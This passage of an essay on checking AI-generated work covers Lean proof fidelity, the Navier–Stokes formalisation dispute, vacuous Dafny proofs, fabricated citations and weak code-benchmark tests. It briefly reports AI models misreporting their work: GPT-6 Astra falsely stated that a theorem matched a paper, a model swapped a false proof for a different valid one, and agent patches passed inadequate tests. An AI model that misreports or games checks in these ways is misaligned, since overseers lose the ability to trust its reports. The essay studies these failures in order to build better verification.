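| Technically correct, but not on the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct on the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 137 flawed responses contain reasoning errors, and the 50 in the next row contain interpretation errors. Aletheia answered 13 problems as intended. The team found no earlier solution to four of these, of which Aletheia solved two completely and two partly. It rediscovered existing solutions to four others and located published solutions to the remaining five. The team's experts thought none of the four new results would merit a research paper by itself.

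Most misreadings came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations. Aletheia confused two operations that mathematicians both call "convolution", for example. Other problems were misstated at the source. Erdős problem 75 asks about a graph that needs infinitely many colours, and the intended version also limits how many points the graph has. The website had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it. Aletheia's answer matched its source, as the false rule in the waiting-list example matched the manager's note. Rechecking the argument would not have exposed the problem, because the argument was sound.

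The 31.5% precision for technical correctness may make the verifier look worse than it was, because Aletheia could solve few of the 700 problems. If the verifier rejected no correct solutions, then 63 of the 688 responses left after excluding 12 ambiguous cases were correct, or about 9%. The verifier accepted 137 of the 625 wrong responses, a false-accept rate of 22%, which would mean that approval multiplied the odds of correctness by about 4.6. With the same error rates, precision would have been 82% if half the responses had been correct.

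This is the most favourable estimate, because the experts graded only responses that had passed. If the verifier had rejected as many correct solutions as it accepted, its approval would only have about doubled the odds. But Aletheia's loop gives a wrong solution several chances to pass, so the false-accept rate for a single reading was probably below 22%.

Experts sometimes disagreed about whether an ordinary-language proof was correct. Five mathematicians graded a solution that justified an important step by saying that "standard comparison theorems" implied it. Four accepted the step and one found it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The team eventually used a different solution to that problem.

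### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write proofs that a computer checks. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains the central idea that statements are types and proofs are terms. In programming, a type limits what a value can be, so a value of type "real number" cannot be a word. In Lean, the statement ρ < 1 is itself a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. Lean's kernel checks a proof by mechanically confirming that the term has the required type.

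Users usually build these terms with commands called tactics rather than writing them by hand. Tactics reduce the statement to simpler goals until nothing remains to prove. Users also cite theorems from Mathlib, a large library of established results.

The kernel is a truth check for the formal statement because it checks only the finished proof term. Whether a model guessed, searched for months or copied a flawed argument does not affect the verdict. A proof with a gap fails, however fluent it is. In a Lean proof, whoever wrote the disputed step would have to name an actual theorem and show that its conditions held.

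*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a successful check as establishing the encoded proposition relative to the kernel, definitions, imported results and axioms. Reviewers can inspect much of this automatically. They can search for "sorry", Lean's keyword for an unproved step, and list every axiom a theorem uses. A tool called Comparator can confirm that the finished proof establishes the statement in a separate file, even if the proof's code is designed to deceive.

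### Provable, but not what was meant

The false claim about the waiting list, that a rise of 20% and a fall of 20% leave 500 names unchanged, has a formal version that Lean can prove:

```
theorem list_unchanged :
  500 * (1 + 20/100) * (1 - 20/100) = 500
```

The formula looks right, but it does not specify what kind of numbers it uses, so Lean treats them as natural numbers, for which division rounds down. This makes 20/100 equal to 0, and the equation becomes 500 × 1 × 1 = 500. With fractions allowed, the left side is 480 and the theorem is false. The kernel correctly accepts the first version, which is a true statement about whole-number arithmetic. But the theorem lacks fidelity, which is agreement between a formal statement and the informal claim it is meant to express.

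Lean would have stopped Aletheia's errors of reasoning but not its errors of interpretation. If the team had required a Lean proof of each problem as Aletheia interpreted it, none of the 137 flawed arguments should have passed. All 63 technically correct solutions could still have passed, though only 13 of them answered the intended question. Writing a formal statement might have exposed some of the ambiguities, but only to a reader who knew what Erdős meant. Feng and colleagues also note that Lean covers only a small part of the mathematical literature, so a model restricted to Lean has fewer results to build on.

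Mismatches in research are harder to see than the one in the waiting-list theorem. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines an OpenAI paper that claims to construct a two-dimensional geometric object with certain properties. The Lean theorem shows that an object with those properties exists but does not require it to be two-dimensional, so the theorem is weaker than the paper's claim. OpenAI disclosed the omission in its project notes. GPT-6 Astra had access to all the project's files when it reviewed the work, but it concentrated on the details of the proof and wrongly reported that the theorem matched the paper's claim.

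The main theorem's declaration consists of little more than the name "MainStatement", so a reader has to follow the definitions behind that name. Shen and colleagues built a tool that traced these definitions and ignored the proofs, which cannot change what a theorem states. It found that 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations affect the theorem's meaning.

### What people still have to read

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof that had no unproved steps and used only three standard axioms. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much a person would have to read to judge whether the formal statements match the intended claims. The files containing the statements took up 55.6 kilobytes, about a quarter of 1% of the 20.6 megabytes of proofs.

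The small size is somewhat misleading, because the statement files contain 218 definitions written for the project. Many people have already read Mathlib's standard definitions, but someone has to compare each new one with the concept it is supposed to capture. The statement files for one result, about the closest vector problem, contain 40 such definitions, including versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP, while two other results need only three each. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the files longer.

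The paper acknowledges that the 218 definitions vary in difficulty, and some may be routine. The project's records list the work as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that a model rather than a human expert did the recorded review, though a human could also have read the work without recording it.

Kallel and El Louadi illustrate the problem with one of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. A critic claimed that OpenAI's groups did not satisfy a condition the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the criticism, and others found an apparent error in it, but the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. By contrast, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, five mathematicians published on the same day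 a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves. Mathematicians accepted that result within weeks.

The Lean proof settles more of the Connes dispute than Kallel and El Louadi allow. By their account, the formal statement includes the contested condition and defines it in the standard way. The kernel has therefore checked that the constructed groups meet the condition, so the objection cannot refute the Lean theorem unless the kernel is faulty. The objection could still apply to the written argument. The other definitions also may not match Connes's conjecture. Kallel and El Louadi point to one that covers only representations of a certain kind, and an expert would need to judge whether this restriction matters.

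Besides definitions, the order of phrases in a statement can cause a mismatch. Kallel and El Louadi also describe a problem that N. Scharf pointed out in 2017 in the work behind the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. A bound contained a constant that could vary between packings, while the intended statement required the same constant for every packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

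### Can another check establish fidelity?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can certify, even in principle, that a formal statement is faithful to an informal question. Comparing the two mechanically would require a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to confirm that this version was faithful, which is the original problem. The process can end only when a person judges that a formal object has the intended meaning. They take the argument from James Fetzer, who made it in 1988 about computer programs and physical machines.

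The argument rules out a formal proof of fidelity, but other checks can still provide evidence. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could provide such evidence, using 197 cases from 18 Lean projects. Each case pairs an informal claim with a formal statement and the definitions it depends on. The claim and the statement matched in 87 cases and did not match in 110. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time.

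Judging by its scores, it accepted about 71 of the 87 faithful statements and about 18 of the 110 unfaithful ones. Used as a filter, it would multiply the odds that a statement is faithful by about five, which is useful, but it would still accept about one in six unfaithful statements. The result may also somewhat overstate its accuracy, because GPT-6 Astra supplied the initial labels and a person reviewed only the cases GPT-6 Astra was unsure about. If both models misread a statement in the same way, the benchmark would count the error as a correct answer.

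Developers can make this work easier. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that put its main statements and all the definitions they need beyond Mathlib into a single 170-line file, less than 1% of the project's length. The researchers used Comparator to confirm that the proofs matched the statements in that file. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code. The team and an author of the original mathematical paper then checked the main theorem's definitions down to Lean's most basic terms, looking for weakened conclusions and extra assumptions.

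### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

Even when a formal theorem matches its informal counterpart, the formal proof may differ from the written one. This became a public issue after 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The theorem states that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force drives it. It does not cover the case without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI released the Lean code alongside a manuscript that, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), is 166 pages long.

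Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean code does not verify the manuscript's proof. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They object that a model generating Lean code will keep changing a proof until the kernel accepts it, and so may replace a mistake in the written argument with something that works.

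They demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), even though the written proof was wrong.

In the Navier–Stokes work, Bastounis and colleagues found two substantial differences between the manuscript and the Lean version. The first is in an estimate for a function obtained by reversing a differential operation on another function, F. To control the new function's first m derivatives, the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version needs m + 5. The second is in a bound on a term that involves pressure. The manuscript's bound depends on a local measure of velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply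 the velocity changes, and its proof uses a different argument.

The first difference gives little reason to doubt the manuscript. Its proof breaks F into waves of different frequencies and needs the contributions from high frequencies to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Controlling m + 4 derivatives makes them shrink like the frequency to the power −(m + 4). Taking m derivatives of the new function costs m powers, and reversing the operation costs one more:

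(m + 4) − m − 1 = 3

A sum over two-dimensional frequencies is finite if its terms decay with a power greater than 2, so a power of 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary theorem that leaves a power of 4, so it needs an extra derivative. This makes Lean's estimate weaker, but it does not indicate a mistake in the written one.

OpenAI describes the repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the manuscript, which need not mean that every argument matches. The kernel has checked a weaker version of the manuscript's first intermediate estimate and a different version of the second. This mismatch matters most to a mathematician who wants to reuse one of those estimates, because they would still have to check the written version. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true.

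Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, even if it could solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop. One reason is that the answer to a hard computational question can determine whether a mathematical object is well defined. The result concerns all possible texts, so it does not show how often models mistranslate ordinary papers. The two Navier–Stokes examples are more relevant to that, but they are too few to estimate a rate.

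### Programs that are verified against too little

A program verifier has the same limitation, since it can check a program only against what someone has specified. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, programmers use "ensures" clauses to state what must be true when part of a program finishes. Without an "ensures" clause, Dafny can still check that the code is well formed and terminates, but it has no stated result to prove.

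In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 Dafny programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, using prompts from an earlier system. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no ensures clause. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a property defined in the program's separate specification.

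The 1.9% figure doesn't mean that the other certificates were all empty, since a clause that requires the output to be twice the input is meaningful even if it refers to nothing in a separate file. The programs without an ensures clause are the clearer problem, because Dafny had proved nothing specific about their output. Most of them were probably correct, but the evidence for this is that 92.6% of all the programs passed the benchmark's basic tests, not that Dafny approved them. The prompts explain at least part of the result, since their example also had no ensures clause.

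An ensures clause can also be too weak. Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list, but the specification that its ensures clause refers to defines a correct result as any number that is at least 0. Dafny will accept a program that always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7, because the specification leaves out the programmer's requirement that the result be the largest number in the list.

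Vempaty and colleagues built a second system that rejects any certificate without a link to the specification. They used it to write programs in Rust, another programming language. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications probably caused some failures, but the translation from Dafny to Rust or faults in the tests could explain others.

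Testing the specifications directly exposed further problems. One such check, Post2Exe, turns the required result into a small program and tests whether that program accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second group that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which includes Post2Exe. A program can therefore be correct even when its specification would also allow an incorrect one.

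### The wider argument over formal checking

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that formal verification would not do for programming what proof does for mathematics. Among other objections, they thought that many real programs were too complex to specify and changed too often. After OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, 162 of them checked by Lean, DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). Their three main criticisms concern specifications, trust in the checker and the usefulness of unreadable proofs.

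DeMillo and Lipton's best-supported criticism concerns specifications. Their example is Euler's formula, which says that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. Euler had ordinary solids in mind, but the total is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula should cover. A formal proof cannot replace that work, because someone has to choose the definition first. But DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal provers will always report failure on interesting theorems. Lean has already accepted a proof of the forced Navier–Stokes result.

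DeMillo and Lipton also argue that a checker is software that people must trust. They cite bugs in Lean that allowed invalid proofs to pass in 2026, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. An independent checker called Nanoda missed the errors too. This is a serious objection, because a second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. But they are wrong to include the language model's reasoning among the things a reader must trust, because the checker verifies the finished proof, whichever model wrote it.

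Their last criticism would apply even if the checker and the statement were both perfect. Mathematicians read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and an unreadable proof shows them only that a theorem is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view. He believes claims Lean has verified, but he considers this close to an appeal to authority and does not feel he knows a result until he has studied it. Both positions concern understanding, and neither is a reason to doubt a formal theorem.

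Formal checking is useful because it lets people concentrate on the part that requires their judgment. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer while a human checks the question. This has become more practical as formal proofs have become easier to write. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes that such proofs were extremely tedious to produce until very recently, whereas OpenAI published its formal and written proofs together.

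Formal checking is especially useful for software that changes often. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes its use on SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, which engineers keep rewriting to run faster on new hardware. The engineers write ordinary Rust code, and the proofs adapt to each new version. If a rewrite changes only how the code does its job, the specification can stay the same, so an expert who has checked it carefully does not have to recheck it for each version.

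## What can a truth check rest on without an answer key or a proof checker?

Without an answer key or a proof checker, a truth check can rest on running code, looking up a record, reading a source or asking an expert. Each can expose a false claim, but only about the point it tests. For example, a working link shows that a page exists, but the page may not support the sentence that cites it.

| Evidence | What would differ if the claim were false | What it cannot detect | Main cost |
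|---|---|---|---|
| Running code against tests | A test would fail | Faults on inputs that no test tries; wrong expected results | Writing good tests |
| Looking up a record in a registry | No record would match | Whether the work supports the claim | A few cents per paper |
| Comparing with retrieved sources | The passages would contradict the claim or fail to support it | Errors and gaps in the sources | Several searches and model calls per claim |
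| Asking a domain expert | The claim would conflict with what the expert knows or finds | Errors the expert shares or does not look for | Skilled people's time |

### Four checks on one citation

Suppose the model in the waiting-list example cites a journal article for the rule that equal percentage changes cancel. A reader can check whether the reference looks right, whether the article exists, whether it supports the rule, and whether the rule is true. A citation can pass one of these checks and fail the next.

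Language models write convincing references, so looking right shows only that a reference is plausible. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated references from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI research conferences. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper. In 66 of the references, nothing matched a real work. Another 27 mixed real and invented details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote.

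One fabricated reference named its author as "Firstname Lastname", and another cited "John Smith and Jane Doe". Reviewers who missed those were probably not checking the references at all, so the fabrications may have been easier to spot than their success suggests. Ansari argues instead that they got through because each combined several kinds of deception.

Looking up a reference in a bibliographic database tests whether the work exists, provided the lookup compares the authors and title as well as following the link. In about a third of Ansari's cases, the reference had a working identifier that led to a different, real paper. Finding the reference in another paper's bibliography does not prove that the work exists. One of the fabricated references had appeared in an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it.

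Counts of fabricated references depend on the definition. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 papers. The 53 papers are about 1% of that total and include only cases that its staff confirmed. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted works that appeared not to exist and references with substantially wrong author lists. It found at least two likely fabrications in roughly 5% of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. In an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences, described in Nature (2026), the share with at least one potentially fabricated reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

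Peer review may stop some of these papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found suspect references in a larger share of preprints under review for computational linguistics conferences than of accepted papers. But the reviewers may have rejected those papers for other faults.

Registry checks also raise false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education research, confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, but most of the references it flagged were real works with mismatched details or valid variants, so a failed lookup is a reason to search further. Russinovich and colleagues' checker sends unmatched references to a web search, and one large scan cost only about $0.04 per paper. According to Fortune (2026), another AI conference, ICLR, has hired GPTZero to check submissions during review.

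A false reference does not prove that the claim it is cited for is false. The NeurIPS organisers told Fortune that some authors may have given a model a partial description of a work and asked it to format the reference. The model could then have garbled the details of a real article that supports the claim.

### Does the source support the claim?

Software can match a title or find an exact quotation, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim usually takes a person or a language model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, built a checker for questions with many right answers, such as who worked for both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School. A model called the reader goes through 200 Wikipedia passages one at a time and lists every possible answer. The system then tests each candidate:

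1. A model splits the question into parts. Here it asks whether the candidate is a person, worked at Curtis and worked at Juilliard.
2. For each factual part, the system retrieves one more passage about the candidate.
3. A model reads the evidence and answers "true" or "false" for each part. The system keeps the candidate only if every answer is "true".

The extra search matters because one passage may place a musician at Juilliard while another places her at Curtis. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the reader, the check raised precision on one benchmark from 10% to 31%, but the share of right answers the system returned fell from 70% to 60%. With a 70-billion-parameter reader and the same small checker, precision rose only from 28% to 37%.

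The check raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 4 for the small reader and about 1.5 for the large one. This fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. The precision figures are probably too low, because more than half of the errors that Chen and colleagues examined by hand came from faulty annotations, such as a right answer missing from the official list.

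A retrieval check can also reject true claims because its sources are incomplete. Chen and colleagues searched a copy of Wikipedia from August 2021, which could not support claims about later events.

### Faithful to the source but wrong

Even a perfect comparison with a source shows only whether an answer is faithful to that source, which may itself be wrong. In the waiting-list example, a check that treats the manager's note as true will accept the wrong answer, 500, and may reject the right one, 480, because 480 contradicts the note's false rule.

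Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a reward model to separate the two judgments. In their example, the question is when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The supporting document says the novel was published in 1949, and the answer says Orwell wrote it in 1949, when he had in fact written it in 1948. The example is not ideal, because the document is correct and doesn't support the answer, since it gives 1949 only as the date of publication.

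The training data, from a Tencent search engine, contained 93,322 sentences from answers to 2,133 queries, and 87% of the sentences were correct. One person marked whether each sentence agreed with the supporting documents. A second person then used web searches and reference works to judge whether it was true, and wrote a short reason that started from the first person's label. The truth labels could therefore disagree with the documents.

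The reward model learned to write the same sequence for each sentence: a faithfulness judgment, some reasoning and a correctness judgment. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

reward = correctness score + 0.5 × faithfulness score

Ma and colleagues added a bonus for catching incorrect sentences and a penalty for missing them. Without the bonus and penalty, reinforcement learning made the model worse at finding incorrect sentences. They attribute this to the large majority of sentences being correct. A surplus of correct steps can make process reward models lenient in the same way.

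The table compares the reward models on 214 held-out queries. F1 combines the share of incorrect sentences that a model finds with the share of its objections that are right. The last column shows how often the model identified the worst answer to a query, usually from a set of four.

| Reward model | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole answers | 0.256 | 32.2% |
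| Trained on the correctness of each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Faithfulness, then correctness | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| Faithfulness, reasoning, then correctness | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

The full sequence gave the best results, but the gains were small and the model is still a weak detector. Labeling every sentence incorrect would score about 0.22 on the first measure. When the model grades a new answer, its only inputs are the query, the documents and the answer, so it can detect an error in a source only if it learned the correct fact in training.

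The reward model worked better for training a generator when Ma and colleagues combined it with a second model that rewarded useful answers. The number of fully correct answers rose from 48 to 59 on 94 difficult Tencent queries, and from 66 to 86 on 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset. Training with the usefulness reward alone reached 53 and 76, so that reward accounts for part of the gain. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and may have missed plausible errors on CRUD, where it had no list of known mistakes.

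### When deleting an error breaks the argument

So far each claim has stood alone. In an argument, a claim can be true and still lose its support when a checker removes an earlier one. Suppose the model had written:

1. The list began the year with 500 names.
2. Equal percentage changes cancel.
3. So the list ended the year at 500.
4. So the list did not grow over the year.

A fact checker that checked each claim separately would delete claims 2 and 3, which are false, and keep claim 4, which is true because the list ended at 480. The remaining statements would be true, but they would no longer form an argument because none of them gives a reason for claim 4.

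Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, define a stricter standard. A sequence of claims is coherently factual if a reader can deduce each one from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. Their method looks for a part of the model's answer that meets this standard:

1. A model splits the answer into claims and draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to those that depend on it. In the example, the arrows run from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4.
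2. Each claim gets a risk score. The system generates five other answers to the same question, and a claim that appears in few of them is riskier. One version also takes account of the scores of the claims that depend on it.
3. The system keeps the claims whose risk is below a threshold, then removes any claim that has lost one it depends on. Deleting claim 2 therefore removes 3 and 4 as well.

The risk score measures consistency, so it cannot by itself expose an error that the model repeats every time. The evidence about truth comes from people, who judge the claims in a set of calibration answers. The researchers use these judgments to set the threshold. For each answer, they find the breaking point, which is the lowest threshold at which the filtered version includes a false or unsupported claim.

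They then choose a threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any risk score into a bound on the error rate. Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and the developer will tolerate errors in 10% of filtered answers. The method sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest breaking point. A new answer contains an error after filtering only if its breaking point is below the threshold, which would place it among the lowest ten of the 100. If the new answer comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so its chance of containing an error is at most 10%.

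In general, with n calibration answers and a tolerated error rate of α, the guarantee is:

1 − α ≤ P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower limit is the useful one for safety. The upper limit shows that the method deletes little more than it has to, but that limit holds only if the graphs are good and every original answer contains an error.

The guarantee is an average over many answers, so a particular kind of problem may have a much higher error rate. It applies only if new answers resemble the calibration answers, and they may not if the generator or subject changes. It also depends on what the annotators count as true and deducible. An empty answer meets the guarantee because it contains no errors, so meeting it does not make an answer useful. If the model often repeats its mistakes, the threshold has to be so strict that little text remains.

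On competition mathematics, the filtered answers met the stricter standard 90% of the time while keeping about 80% of their claims. An earlier method that judged each claim separately missed its targets under this standard. GPT also tried to complete the filtered answers from each method. With a 5% tolerated error rate, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% after coherent filtering but only to 26% after separate filtering, perhaps because a connected argument is easier to build on.

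The method depends on a model to draw the graph, and GPT-4o did poorly on long answers. It also produced meaningless graphs for biographies, some with circular dependencies. Most facts in a biography do not follow from one another, so checking them separately is more appropriate.

### What a passing test shows

For code, a test can expose a false claim of correctness without a complete answer key by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with expected ones. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that researchers in the field call a patch "plausible" when it passes a given set of tests and "correct" only when it meets the actual requirement. A test can encode the wrong requirement, and no finite set of tests covers every input. The software that runs the tests can also mislead, as in one early set of experiments where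 the patched program helped to judge its own results.

Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs and requested changes in open-source Python projects. An AI agent passes if its patch satisfies tests from the original project. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened those tests by having a model write new ones for relevant code that the original tests never ran. The model then created subtly wrong patches that passed and wrote more tests to catch them.

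The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task involved sending a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed it but failed when the password was a number. Strengthening a task's tests cost about $5.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct, because a test can require more than the task does. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them enforced details of the original developers' solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the figure to 15.2%.

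A later study suggests that more over-strict tests remained. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 90 patches to Django, a web framework, that the stronger tests had labelled wrong or correct. They changed eight labels from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong, which left 55 wrong patches. For the 52 wrong patches that had failed a test, a model then classified the behaviour the test checked as required by the task in 6 cases, not required in 32 and unclear in 14. These are one model's judgments on one project, but they make 19.8% look more like an upper estimate.

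A checker that can run code may still miss the input that exposes a bug. In the same study, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the patches and could write and run their own tests. At its default effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 47% of the wrong patches and 94% of the correct ones, for about 9 cents per review. Its acceptance therefore doubles the odds that a patch is correct. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every effort level, although some of those acceptances may have been right if the study's tests were too strict.

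Over-strict tests can also make agents look worse than they are. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined tasks where a reasonable fix might fail the tests, loosened one requirement in each and regraded patches that had failed. Between 64% and 72% of these patches then passed, depending on how the researchers loosened the requirement. On tasks that had raised no such concern, 32% passed. Passing a looser test does not prove a patch correct, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either rate.

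A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult successor, are broken. Some have tests that require details missing from the instructions, while others have tests that pass incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after the audit.

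### What experts add

Experts can judge whether work meets requirements that nobody has turned into tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three projects. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Roughly half of the patches that passed automated tests would not have been accepted, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among reviewers.

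The maintainers rejected some patches because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. So the rejections do not show that half of the patches were wrong. The agents also could not revise their work after feedback, which human contributors usually can. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

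The adjustment was necessary because experts disagree. When the maintainers reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. On average, they rated those patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

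An expert who only reads an answer is making a better-informed plausibility check. The review becomes a truth check when the expert runs the code, looks up the record or finds a source that could contradict the claim. Even a truth check can fail: the doctors described earlier searched the internet and still rejected fewer than half of a model's wrong medical answers.

OpenAI took more care than most in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Five software engineers reviewed each suspect task, and each formed a judgment from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, which reduces the risk that an earlier verdict will sway the reviewer. The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, compared with 200 for the automated review. They also found tests that let incomplete work pass in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review.

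## How should the layers be arranged and tested?

Developers should arrange the layers so that only a truth check can approve an answer, and should test the layers together on the generator's own errors. Plausibility checks can still help decide which answers to examine, rank or rewrite. How strict each layer should be depends on whether the generator can try again and how much more harm a wrong answer does than no answer.

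### Look for new evidence before adding checks

In the thousand-candidate example, the coherence gate and the correctness scorer together reach 83.5% precision, and most of the wrong answers they accept are polished errors. Suppose the developer keeps the gate but replaces the scorer with one that accepts 10% of polished errors instead of 60%, perhaps because it redoes the arithmetic.

| Candidates | Pass the gate | Original scorer accepts | New scorer accepts |
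|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 475 | 427.5 | 427.5 |
| Clumsy errors | 35 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Polished errors | 135 | 81 | 13.5 |
| Precision | | 83.5% | 96.2% |

About one accepted answer in 26 is now wrong, compared with one in six before, and the pipeline loses no additional correct answers.

Asking more judges of the same kind is often easier than finding new evidence, but the benefit is hard to predict. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers written by Llama-3.1-70B to compare a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1% with a single verdict, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%, so the ratio of the two rates fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight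 judges, and a majority vote confirms errors like these. But on the science questions in GPQA, nine verdicts cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised the system's accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

A reviewer from another developer may notice different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A review by Opus 4.6 in a new session and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer.

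Repeating a check can still be worthwhile if it costs very little. In the main example from *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, the gates' verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, and the gates never reject a correct answer. If each gate costs a thousandth of what a correct answer is worth, the best number of gates is 15. If the gates were independent, the best number would be six, because almost no wrong answers would remain for a seventh to reject. This argument fails when the gates also reject correct answers, since extra gates can then lower precision.

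### Report plausibility and truth separately

A pipeline should report plausibility and truth as separate verdicts because failures of each need different fixes. The garbled "480 names end. Is times 0.96." needs a rewrite, while the fluent but wrong "The two changes cancel, so the list ended at 500" needs a new calculation. A combined score doesn't show which fix is needed. Separate verdicts take more work to test because each needs its own labels. If nobody will read the output, as when one program passes a number to another, the developer can omit the plausibility verdict.

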